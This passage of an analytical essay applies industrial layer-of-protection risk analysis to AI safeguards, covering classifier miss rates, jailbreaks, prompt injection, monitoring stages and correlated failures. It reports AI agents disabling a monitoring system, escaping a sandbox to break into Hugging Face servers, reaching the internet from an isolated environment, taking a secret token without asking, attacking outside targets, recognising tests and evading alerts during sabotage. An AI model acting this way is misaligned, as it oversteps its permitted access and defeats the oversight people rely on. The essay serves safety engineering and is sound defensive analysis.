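| Demand | Each dangerous request that reaches the safeguard | Each unauthorized action that reaches the safeguard |
| Protection layers | Refusal training, input classifier, output classifier | Sandbox that blocks access, monitor that can stop the agent, human approval |
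| PFD | Share of dangerous requests that get through | Share of unauthorized actions that get through |
| Conditional modifier | Probability that the person can use the answer to cause harm | Probability that no other copy of the files exists |
| Tolerable frequency | Weapon attacks accepted per year | Serious data losses accepted per year |

The definition of PFD applies unchanged to AI safeguards. If 1,000 dangerous requests reach a classifier and 40 get through, its PFD on those requests is 0.04. When each request has a new chance of failure, multiplying the number of requests per year by the PFD gives the correct number of failures, even at a million requests a year.

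The demand is harder to translate, because one request is rarely enough to cause a disaster. OpenAI worries less about a single answer on biological weapons getting past one safeguard, since it expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps. In hacking, a user can also split an attack into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several accounts. OpenAI therefore assesses the risk of a whole operation.

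Suppose an attacker needs five dangerous answers, and each request has a 0.04 chance of getting through. With one try for each answer, the attacker gets all five with probability 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. With 20 independent tries for each, the chance of getting a given answer is 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56, and the chance of getting all five is about one in 18. The safeguard's PFD is 0.04 in both cases, so a developer who knows only the PFD cannot tell which result applies.

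Refusal training may count as a protection layer against misuse because it acts after a dangerous request arrives. Training an agent to stay within its instructions, by contrast, makes it less likely to begin an unauthorized action, much as maintenance makes a gauge less likely to stick. That effect belongs in the frequency of the initiating event, so an analyst who also listed the training as a layer would count it twice. This matters because OpenAI regards such training as its main protection against unauthorized actions and monitoring as an additional one.

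An agent may also disable the layer that should stop it. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents disabled an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. LOPA gives no credit to a layer that the initiating event can disable.

A monitor counts as a layer only if someone or something can act on its warning in time, just as an operator must be able to act on an alarm. The Indian business site NDTV Profit reports that urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes. Research models stop producing output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese news site IT之家. That is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes hours, but too slow to prevent an agent from deleting a folder, which can take a second.

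In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its improved monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published. Unlike these monitors, the ones for customers' agents do not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff, so an analyst could credit them only where they can pause the agent automatically or the customer can respond in time.

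### Three safeguards that each miss 4 percent

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 malicious requests a year, and one in 1,000 would lead to serious harm if the model answered it. Without safeguards there would be 1,000 serious harms a year. If the developer tolerates 0.1 a year, or one every ten years, the safeguards together need a PFD of 0.1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, which is an RRF of 10,000.

The developer has refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier, and each misses 4 percent of malicious requests. If the three fail independently, their combined PFD is 0.04³ = 0.000064 and their RRF is 15,625, so the safeguards appear to exceed the requirement. The model would answer 64 malicious requests a year, which would cause 0.064 serious harms.

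The margin is smaller than it looks. If each safeguard missed 5 percent instead of 4, the RRF would be 8,000, which is below the requirement. The highest miss rate per safeguard that still meets the requirement is about 4.6 percent.

Both inputs to the figure of 1,000 harms are also doubtful. A developer can count only the malicious requests it recognizes, and those that get past every classifier are the least likely to be counted. The proportion of malicious requests that would lead to harm depends on people's intentions, skills and access to materials, which the developer can't observe. If that proportion were one in 100, the required RRF would be 100,000.

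### Who decides what is tolerable

The limit of 0.1 harms a year is an assumption, and the requirement depends directly on it. The last column of the table below assumes three equally good safeguards that fail independently.

| Tolerated harms per year | Required RRF | Highest miss rate for each safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

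A limit ten times stricter requires each safeguard to miss only about half as many requests. Strict limits therefore look easy to meet, mostly because of the assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

OpenAI states its own criteria in words rather than numbers. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage of development, in which staff judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. A reviewer could use these criteria to reject weak safeguards, but could not derive a risk reduction factor (RRF) from them.

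Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarises another OpenAI policy, which defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This definition sets a severity, but LOPA also needs a frequency.

HSE's criterion for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people includes a frequency of once in 5,000 years. An AI developer could not simply adopt it, because HSE warned against applying it to very different risks.

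Someone would also have to decide what the limit covers. HSE's criterion applies to one site, but people all over the world can use the same AI model, and several companies offer models with similar abilities. If ten developers each used the whole limit, the total risk would be ten times the limit. A company can divide a limit within a plant it owns, but no AI developer can assign shares to its competitors.

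### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction p of demands. If the results of the tests are independent, the probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject the possibility that the PFD is p or worse with 95 percent confidence, testers need this probability to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3 ÷ p. If one test fails, the testers need more tests to support the same claim.

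| PFD to demonstrate | Tests with no failure | Tests with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A developer can send 30,000 requests to a model in a short time, so the number of tests alone is not the obstacle.

The safeguards in the example would still probably fail this test. With a true combined PFD of 0.000064, they would miss about two of the 30,000 requests on average, and the chance of missing none is only about one in seven. A developer who wants to demonstrate an RRF of 10,000 needs either safeguards much better than the requirement or many more tests.

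Testing each safeguard separately takes fewer requests than testing the complete set. If about 3,000 requests were sent to a safeguard and 4 percent got through, the test would show with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below the 4.6 percent limit. Three such tests take 9,000 requests instead of 30,000 or more. But multiplying their results, unlike testing the complete set, requires assuming that the safeguards fail independently, and Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment can justify this assumption at very low failure probabilities.

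Even a perfect test record predicts less than it seems to. Suppose nothing is known about a safeguard beforehand, so every PFD between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After n tests without a failure, the probability that it also passes the next n demands is:

(n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1)

This ratio is close to one half for any large n. Its numerator and denominator come from averaging (1 − p)ⁿ and (1 − p)²ⁿ over all values of p, which gives 1/(n + 1) and 1/(2n + 1). After 30,000 clean tests, the chance of another 30,000 clean demands is therefore about even. The model in the example receives that many malicious requests in 11 days. A developer with good prior reasons to trust the safeguard could claim a higher chance, but the claim would depend heavily on those reasons.

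### Users who adapt

The formula for n holds only if the tests resemble real demands and are independent of each other. If testers write 300 dangerous requests and reword each one 100 times, they have 30,000 prompts, but these may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests.

A malicious user also learns from each refusal. OpenAI reports that the security company Gray Swan tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The test used 1,810 curated attacks on coding, computer use and other tasks. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 percent against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

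This result doesn't determine the PFD for a single attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 0.6 percent per attempt would produce 8.5 percent over 15 attempts. At the other extreme, if attacks always succeeded in 8.5 percent of scenarios and never in the rest, the single-attempt rate would be 8.5 percent. More attempts would help an attacker only in the first case.

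OpenAI's own tests of the same kind of attack gave a much better result. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of queries, which corresponds to an RRF of about 480, whereas Gray Swan's 8.5 percent attack success rate corresponds to an RRF of about 12. The tests used different attacks and counted success differently. OpenAI also used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both in these tests and in its approach to training the model. An analyst who needs one figure for the worksheet would have to decide which attacker resembles the people who will use the model.

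A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and people can share one that works. Each failure is then no longer a fresh, separate event. Suppose someone discovers a reusable jailbreak for the model in the example twice a year, the developer takes a week to fix it, and one in ten malicious requests uses it in the meantime. The share of malicious requests that get through this way is:

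2 × (7 ÷ 365) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0038

This is 38 times the required PFD and would cause about 3.8 serious harms a year. If the developer fixed each jailbreak within an hour, there would be about 0.02 serious harms a year. The result depends on how often the protection breaks and how long it stays broken, as with a hidden fault in a petrol tank's trip. The calculation doesn't use the miss rate from tests.

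### Models that change or recognize tests

Developers update their models and classifiers often, and each update may create a weakness that earlier tests could not have found. OpenAI repeats its tests of known jailbreaks on new versions. This is good practice, but it shows only that old attacks no longer work. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated a near-final version of Astra rather than the one customers received. A developer that strictly followed IEC 61511's rule on revised devices would have to restart its count of clean tests after every update.

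A model may also notice that it is being tested. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and testers can search it for signs of this awareness. In simulated coding tasks at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent in the real conversations behind those tasks, which came from several models. Apollo found rates of 41.1 percent at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Because these rates were so high and it had tested for only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence in either direction.

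If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes half of them, at most 15,000 of 30,000 clean tests count as evidence. That supports a PFD of 0.0002 instead of 0.0001. The number of tests that count could be lower, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

A test can also exaggerate the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges and found that it sometimes attacked outside targets. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how far this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that the target was fake, the result would overstate the risk. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own simulation and tried to remove the effect of test awareness by excluding every task in which either model mentioned a test.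 Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags, so stated awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement.

### Published failure rates

The results below come from OpenAI's system card and describe GPT-6 Astra's own behaviour.

| Test | Cases | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding tasks inside OpenAI | 54,218 | 34 serious flags | 0.063% |
| AISI, attack on outside targets, rules do not mention internet access | 499 | 60 | 12% |
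| AISI, the same, rules forbid internet access more explicitly | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Apollo, false data labels in a research task | 10,000 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Apollo, the same, prompt explains the harm from false data | 20,000 | 0 | 0% |

For the coding tasks, OpenAI took past conversations between its employees and Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra produce a new final turn for each. Another model simulated the computer tools' responses. A monitor then rated Astra's behaviour. A serious flag meant that Astra had done something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

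These are frequencies of initiating events, because they measure how often the model began something harmful. A company that gave Astra 1,000,000 similar tasks a year would have about 630 such events, and would need monitors, sandboxes or approvals to stop them from doing damage. The count includes only behaviour that the monitor flagged, so the true number may be higher. OpenAI also warns that its own use of the model differs from use outside OpenAI.

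AISI's two results show that a clearer rule about internet access made the attacks about 30 times rarer. The frequency of attacks therefore depends heavily on the mix of demands, and an analyst cannot assign the model a single frequency without knowing how carefully its users write their instructions.

Apollo's 20,000 runs without a false label are nearly enough to support a PFD of 0.0001. With 95 percent confidence, the false-label rate on the task tested is below 0.00015. But all the runs involved the same kind of task with the same explanation, so they are weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

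Training can reduce these frequencies. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo taught two older models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI noted that the models' greater awareness of being tested may have affected the results.

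Figures for classifiers and monitors are less precise. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a summary of research papers, describes classifiers that Google DeepMind tested against requests for help with hacking. Known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1 percent of the time with every method, so no method reached an RRF of 100 against those attacks. Anthropic's similar classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks did well when testers attacked them, but hacking is the more difficult subject, according to the summary.

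OpenAI tested its monitors by instructing Astra to carry out hidden sabotage alongside a normal coding task. Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor that could see all of the model's reasoning and actions. But under the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses, it sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons the security team. The second result matters more for LOPA, because an alert can stop the sabotage only if someone reads it in time.

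### Checking what a monitor let through

Developers can also estimate a PFD from real use. NDTV Profit describes an OpenAI system that first screens agents with activation probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The system then sends a random 5 percent of the unflagged activity to a more capable AI reviewer.

Suppose the probes flag 180 real cases of misbehaviour in a month, and the reviewer finds one more in the random sample. The sample covers a twentieth of the unflagged activity, so one case suggests the probes missed about 20 in total, and their PFD is about 20 ÷ 200 = 0.1. If the reviewer finds none, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the probes missed fewer than about 60 cases, so the PFD could be as high as 60 ÷ 240 = 0.25. A larger sample would narrow the range but require more computing power.

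The sample reflects real use better than tests written in advance, because it contains the actual mix of tasks and current attacks and changes when users change. But the estimate leaves out any misbehaviour that both the probes and the reviewer miss. Diario TI reports that OpenAI checks the sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Internal coding work and the largest training runs skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer, so the 5 percent sample doesn't show how often the reviewer fails there.

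### What the plant rules would allow

A classifier misses a request because of what it learned in training, not because it has worn out, so its failures are systematic, like those of a trip with the wrong set point. Engineers could apply some of IEC 61511's controls on systematic failures to a classifier, for example by reviewing its training data and recording every update. They could not check its decision rule in the same way, because nobody wrote it. The third edition of IEC 61508 is unlikely to address this problem, since its planned AI-related requirements cover only the hazard and risk analysis.

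IEC 61511's limits for ordinary control equipment suggest a cautious approach. If an analyst capped each safeguard's RRF at 10, the three in the example would provide a combined RRF of 1,000 instead of 15,625, and the estimate would be one serious harm from the model a year, ten times the tolerated number. If the analyst also treated all three as parts of one control system and credited only two, the estimate would be ten a year.

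These limits came from experience with control equipment and do not prove that AI classifiers are equally weak. They are useful where a developer has test results but little reason to believe the tests resemble real use. The developer would then have to reduce risk further in other ways, such as by restricting who can use the most dangerous abilities.

### Calculated risk or fixed rules

In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue that developers should mostly avoid such calculations for now. Probabilistic risk analysis requires a complete list of harmful events and a usable estimate for each, and they consider both impractical for systems this new, especially against attackers who adapt.

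They instead recommend choosing from more than 100 strategies that other fields use without calculating probabilities. A developer could make a system fail safe by having it hand control to a person when something unusual happens, or screen its inputs with several different filters. In an earlier project to reduce false statements by an AI system, reviewers judged 15 percent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31 percent. These results show that the catalogue gives engineers ideas, but not how much any strategy reduces risk.

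OpenAI has adopted several rules of this kind. It now believes developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes another proposal, in which developers would track how often a model recognizes tests and stop the process if the rate passed a set threshold. OpenAI also wants to build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but it calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

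A rule can be set without estimating how often attacks will happen, and staff can check whether they followed it. But someone still has to enforce it with equipment that can fail. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no connection. According to NDTV Profit, a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI could not tell from the rule against internet access how likely such an escape was, or whether 15 minutes was fast enough.

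In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three checks, each with a probability of being right. In their example, a care-home robot has to visit several rooms. One check compares the robot's plan with its instructions and with rules such as not disturbing people who are resting. Another uses sensors to decide whether conditions in the building allow the plan, and a third controls the robot's movements.

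Their calculation multiplies conditional probabilities. If the plan is acceptable with probability 0.99, conditions are suitable with probability 0.99 given an acceptable plan, and the movements are safe with probability 0.99 given both, the robot is safe with probability 0.99³ ≈ 0.97. When they have only the three separate probabilities, they use a lower bound that does not assume independence. The three failure probabilities of 0.01 add up to 0.03, so the chance of any failure is at most 0.03 and the robot is safe with probability at least 0.97.

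This resembles LOPA but describes a different arrangement. In LOPA, any one working layer prevents the accident, so three independent layers, each with a PFD of 0.01, all fail on one demand in a million. The robot is safe only if all three checks are right, because each covers a danger the others do not detect. A developer who counted them as three layers against the same event would understate the risk by a factor of about 30,000.

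Bensalem and colleagues list as open questions how to estimate probabilities when an agent's actions depend on one another, and how to keep a guarantee valid when conditions change after release. Gutfraind and Bier prefer rules because of much the same difficulties, but they accept that better data would favour probabilistic methods, which may reduce risk at lower cost.

Plants use both fixed minimums and calculations. HSE expects large petrol tanks to have an automatic trip of at least SIL 1 whatever the LOPA result, and the calculation then determines whether the tank needs something better. A developer could likewise keep a fixed set of minimum safeguards and use calculations to decide what to improve next.

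That use needs less accurate numbers. In the misuse example, ordinary misses cause 0.064 harms a year if the three safeguards fail independently, and reusable jailbreaks cause 3.8. Both figures depend on the same doubtful estimates of how many requests are malicious and how many would lead to harm. If either estimate is ten times too high, both figures fall tenfold, and the developer should still work on fixing jailbreaks faster before improving the classifiers.

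## Whether AI safeguards fail independently

The developer with three safeguards calculated 0.064 serious harms a year by assuming that each safeguard independently misses 4 percent of malicious requests. If 1 percent of malicious requests instead pass all three, the model answers 10,000 of the 1,000,000 it receives each year. One in 1,000 of those leads to serious harm, so there are 10 serious harms a year, 100 times the tolerated 0.1.

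Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal whether they miss the same requests. If refusal training misses 4 percent of malicious requests, the input classifier misses half of those, and the output classifier misses half of what remains, then 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 percent, get through. Each classifier could still miss only 4 percent when tested alone on all malicious requests.

This can happen if some requests are difficult for every safeguard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software. Suppose all three safeguards miss the same 1 percent of requests, and each independently misses about 3 percent of the others. If the developer improves all three until they miss only the difficult 1 percent, each safeguard's measured miss rate falls from about 4 percent to 1 percent. Multiplying the new rates gives 0.001 harms a year, but the true figure is still about 10.

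Testing all three safeguards together would expose the problem quickly. If testers sent 300 varied malicious requests, about three would get through on average, and there would be only a 5 percent chance that none did.

### The layers OpenAI describes

In November 2026 OpenAI described how it combines four layers of protection, from a model's training to its public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes each layer.

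| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Trains the model to behave as its developers intend |
| Security and sandboxing | Limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach |
| Blocking safeguards | Judge users' requests and the model's actions, and stop dangerous ones |
| Monitoring and response | Finds abnormal behaviour, investigates it and intervenes if necessary |

OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. During research it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident that the model is aligned. Employees then use the model for practical work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release it also investigates misuse. An analyst could therefore not give all four layers full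 credit at every stage.

According to Diario TI, the July 2026 Hugging Face incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. An inactive monitor has a PFD of 1, however well it performed in testing. OpenAI concluded from the incident that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models.

### What each pair has in common

Four layers make six pairs, and each pair needs its own independence test. The table lists causes that could plausibly disable both layers in a pair. An analyst would have to ask the developer which causes apply, for example whether a classifier and the model it screens come from the same base model.

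| Pair | What could disable both | What helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and sandboxing | A misaligned model is skilled enough to find a way out | Access limits do not depend on the model's training |
| Alignment and blocking safeguards | A shared base model, or training data with the same gaps | Different base models and training examples |
| Alignment and monitoring | The model leaves its real intentions out of its written reasoning | Records of its actions and network traffic |
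| Sandboxing and blocking safeguards | Both run on servers that one intruder can control | Separate servers and access rights |
| Sandboxing and monitoring | An agent that escapes also disables the monitor | Logs and stop controls the agent cannot reach |
| Blocking safeguards and monitoring | A shared base model, or the same mistaken definition of danger | Monitors that see more than one conversation |

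The failures of alignment and monitoring are the most clearly connected. OpenAI's AI reviewer reads an agent's chain of thought, and OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat than when it leaves it out. If a model learns in training to hide such intentions, its alignment has failed and the monitor has lost some of its evidence for the same reason.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI proposes to reduce this risk by hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work in training. The graders then cannot reward a model for reasoning that merely looks harmless. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. For sensitive work, its monitoring system compares the transcript with network records, which may show an unauthorized connection that is missing from the transcript.

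Blocking safeguards and monitoring can fail together because both examine much the same text. But investigators who look for misuse afterwards can combine evidence from several accounts. A hacker who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests may get past a classifier that checks one request at a time, yet still be caught by an investigator who sees them all. This difference in evidence is a better reason to count blocking and monitoring separately than their different names or teams.

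Staff are a possible common cause of failure for all six pairs, because one company designs the layers and decides whether they are sufficient. If its specialists overlook a dangerous kind of request, they may leave it out of the model's training, the classifier's examples and the monitor's instructions.

### Stages that do not multiply

OpenAI's monitoring system has four stages, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* calls layers. The first two are the activation probes and the AI reviewer. An investigative agent then examines what the reviewer flags. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation determines whether to alert a person.

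A case usually reaches one stage only if the previous stage passes it on, so these stages are not protection layers in LOPA's sense. Suppose each of the first three stages recognises 90 percent of the real misbehaviour that reaches it. The probes pass on 90 percent of cases, and the random 5 percent sample of unflagged activity adds another 0.5 percent. After the reviewer and the investigator, 0.905 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73 percent of cases remain. The system therefore misses about 27 percent, whereas counting the stages as three independent layers would give a miss rate of 0.1 percent.

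The later stages are still useful because they remove false alarms and let people concentrate on serious cases. But they cannot recover a case that an earlier stage dropped unless it is in the sample.

Control Room, OpenAI's stop control, also needs a monitor to trigger it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks before producing more output. When a monitor asks for a job to stop, Control Room marks the number as terminated and refuses further requests. If Control Room becomes unavailable, all requests are refused, much as a shut-off valve closes when it loses power.

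The monitor and Control Room therefore form one protection layer. The monitor serves as its sensor and logic, and Control Room serves as its final element. If two monitors both stop jobs through Control Room, they share that final element, just as the tank's alarm and trip share a valve.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

OpenAI treats alignment as one layer, but developers can combine several alignment techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether seven such techniques would fail under the same conditions.

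They considered seven conditions, which they call failure modes:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the technique's cost, for example in lost performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models begin early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Several AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
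- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but generalises from it in dangerous ways.

For each technique, Dung and Mai used published research to judge whether each condition would leave a non-negligible chance of failure. The counts below come from their summary table.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Training rewards answers that people prefer | 5 |
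| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI system judges answers by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
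| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes, and RLHF shares five of them, so an analyst would have little basis for treating the three as independent. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share none, but Scientist AI is a proposal, and nobody yet knows whether it can be combined with current methods.

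The overlaps depend on uncertain judgements. For example, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory and expect evidence to change it. They also deliberately chose conditions that could affect many techniques, so their list probably shows more overlap than a list of all possible failures would.

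An analyst also can't calculate how likely two techniques are to fail together just from knowing that they share a failure mode. The calculation requires how often the shared condition occurs and how often each technique fails under it. The condition may be common or very rare, and each technique may fail under it one time in a hundred or nine times in ten. Cost is a different kind of problem, because a developer who won't pay for a technique never installs it.

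The analysis covers only techniques for training or designing the model, and leaves out monitoring and sandboxing. Applying several training techniques still produces a single model, which either refuses a request or answers it. In a LOPA, these techniques would normally affect the frequency of bad behaviour or the PFD of one layer, so even techniques with different failure modes would not automatically receive separate credits.

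Dung and Mai advise favouring techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they are less reliable individually. The benefit can be large. Suppose an existing safeguard misses 4 percent of requests. Adding a second one that misses only 2 percent, all of them among the first one's misses, gives a joint miss rate of 2 percent. Adding one that misses 20 percent, independently of the first, gives 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

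### Errors that language models share

Measurements of ordinary language models give some idea of how much dependence to expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The questions came from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
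|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but these factors explained only part of the agreement. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing an architecture added about 8, while a typical pair with neither in common still agreed about 40 percent of the time. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying a classifier from another company may therefore reduce dependence less than a developer hopes.

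One pair of models on Helm came from Google and the company Writer. Both models were wrong on about 22 percent of all questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An analyst who saw only the suppliers' names would probably have counted the models as separate.

This measure describes how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. LOPA requires a different quantity, the conditional probability that the second model is wrong when the first is. A classifier that can only allow or block a malicious request can miss it in just one way, by allowing it. Two such classifiers would therefore always "agree" when both were wrong, even if their failures were independent.

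In another experiment, closer to a safeguard, Kim and colleagues used one model to judge other models' answers. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. An AI reviewer could overlook an agent's mistakes for the same reason. A developer who used that reviewer to check what earlier stages had let through would then underestimate those stages' miss rate.

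They also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the selections were independent and random, all 20 would reject an applicant with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. In the simulation the probability was about 20 percent, so multiplying the individual rejection probabilities gave a result about 60 times too low. Some of the applicants may have been unsuitable, however, and employers that chose the same model would make the same selections.

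*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, on 568 questions. A correlation of 0 means that errors have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The three pairs of models had correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data raised the average only slightly, to 0.78. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

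If the three models' errors were equally large, averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were uncorrelated. Part of the correlation may be hard to avoid, because a surprising event makes every careful forecaster wrong in the same direction.

To see what such a correlation would mean for safeguards, suppose two safeguards each miss a fraction p of requests and their misses have correlation ρ (rho). Then:

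P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the ordinary product, and the second is the covariance of the two misses. With p = 0.04, the results are as follows.

| Correlation of misses | Requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 0.54% |
| 0.3 | 1.3% |
| 0.48 | 2.0% |
| 0.77 | 3.1% |

The fourth row matches the example in which the second safeguard misses half of what the first missed. At the correlation found for forecasts, a second safeguard would reduce the miss rate only from 4 to 3.1 percent.

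This evidence does not justify entering 0.77 in a worksheet for safeguards. A model gets an exam question or a forecast wrong mostly because it lacks knowledge, whereas a classifier may miss a request because the user has disguised its purpose. Classifiers also have their own training, and an output classifier examines the answer, which an input classifier does not. These differences could make safeguard failures less correlated than general models' errors, but a user who searches for requests that defeat every safeguard could make them more correlated.

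The measurements show that different suppliers and designs are weak evidence that models fail independently. All the models in these two papers are older than the ones OpenAI now monitors, but Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among more accurate models, so progress alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

### How much a developer may claim

OpenAI argues for several layers because if one fails, others may prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. This argument does not require the layers to fail independently. Three safeguards cannot all miss a request more often than the best of them does, so the developer in the example has at most 40 serious harms a year, the same number as with a single safeguard. If 1 percent of requests pass all three, the other two safeguards prevent 30 of those harms. That reduction is a good reason to install them, even though the remaining number of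 harms is still far above the limit.

The argument assumes that adding a layer does not weaken the others. At Buncefield, supervisors came to rely on alarms that should have been a backup. AI developers could make the same mistake by giving a model wider access because they trust the monitor. Dung and Mai add that developers should proceed more cautiously if safeguard failures are highly correlated, which they can do only if they know about the correlation.

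A more ambitious position is that developers may multiply the safeguards' miss rates if they correct for dependence. Bensalem and colleagues do this with conditional probabilities. For three safeguards against the same request, the developer would need the second safeguard's miss rate on requests the first missed, and the third's miss rate on requests the first two missed.

A developer who knows only the separate miss rates has to assume that the joint miss rate equals the smallest of them, here 4 percent. This assumption is safe, but it gives no credit for the second and third safeguards. To meet the requirement this way, the developer would need one safeguard that missed only one request in 10,000.

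The beta factor gives a figure between those for full independence and this worst case. The middle rows below use the range Littlewood cited for hardware.

| Share of misses common to all three (β) | Requests that pass all three | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0064% | 0.064 |
| 0.07 | 0.29% | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 1 | 4% | 40 |

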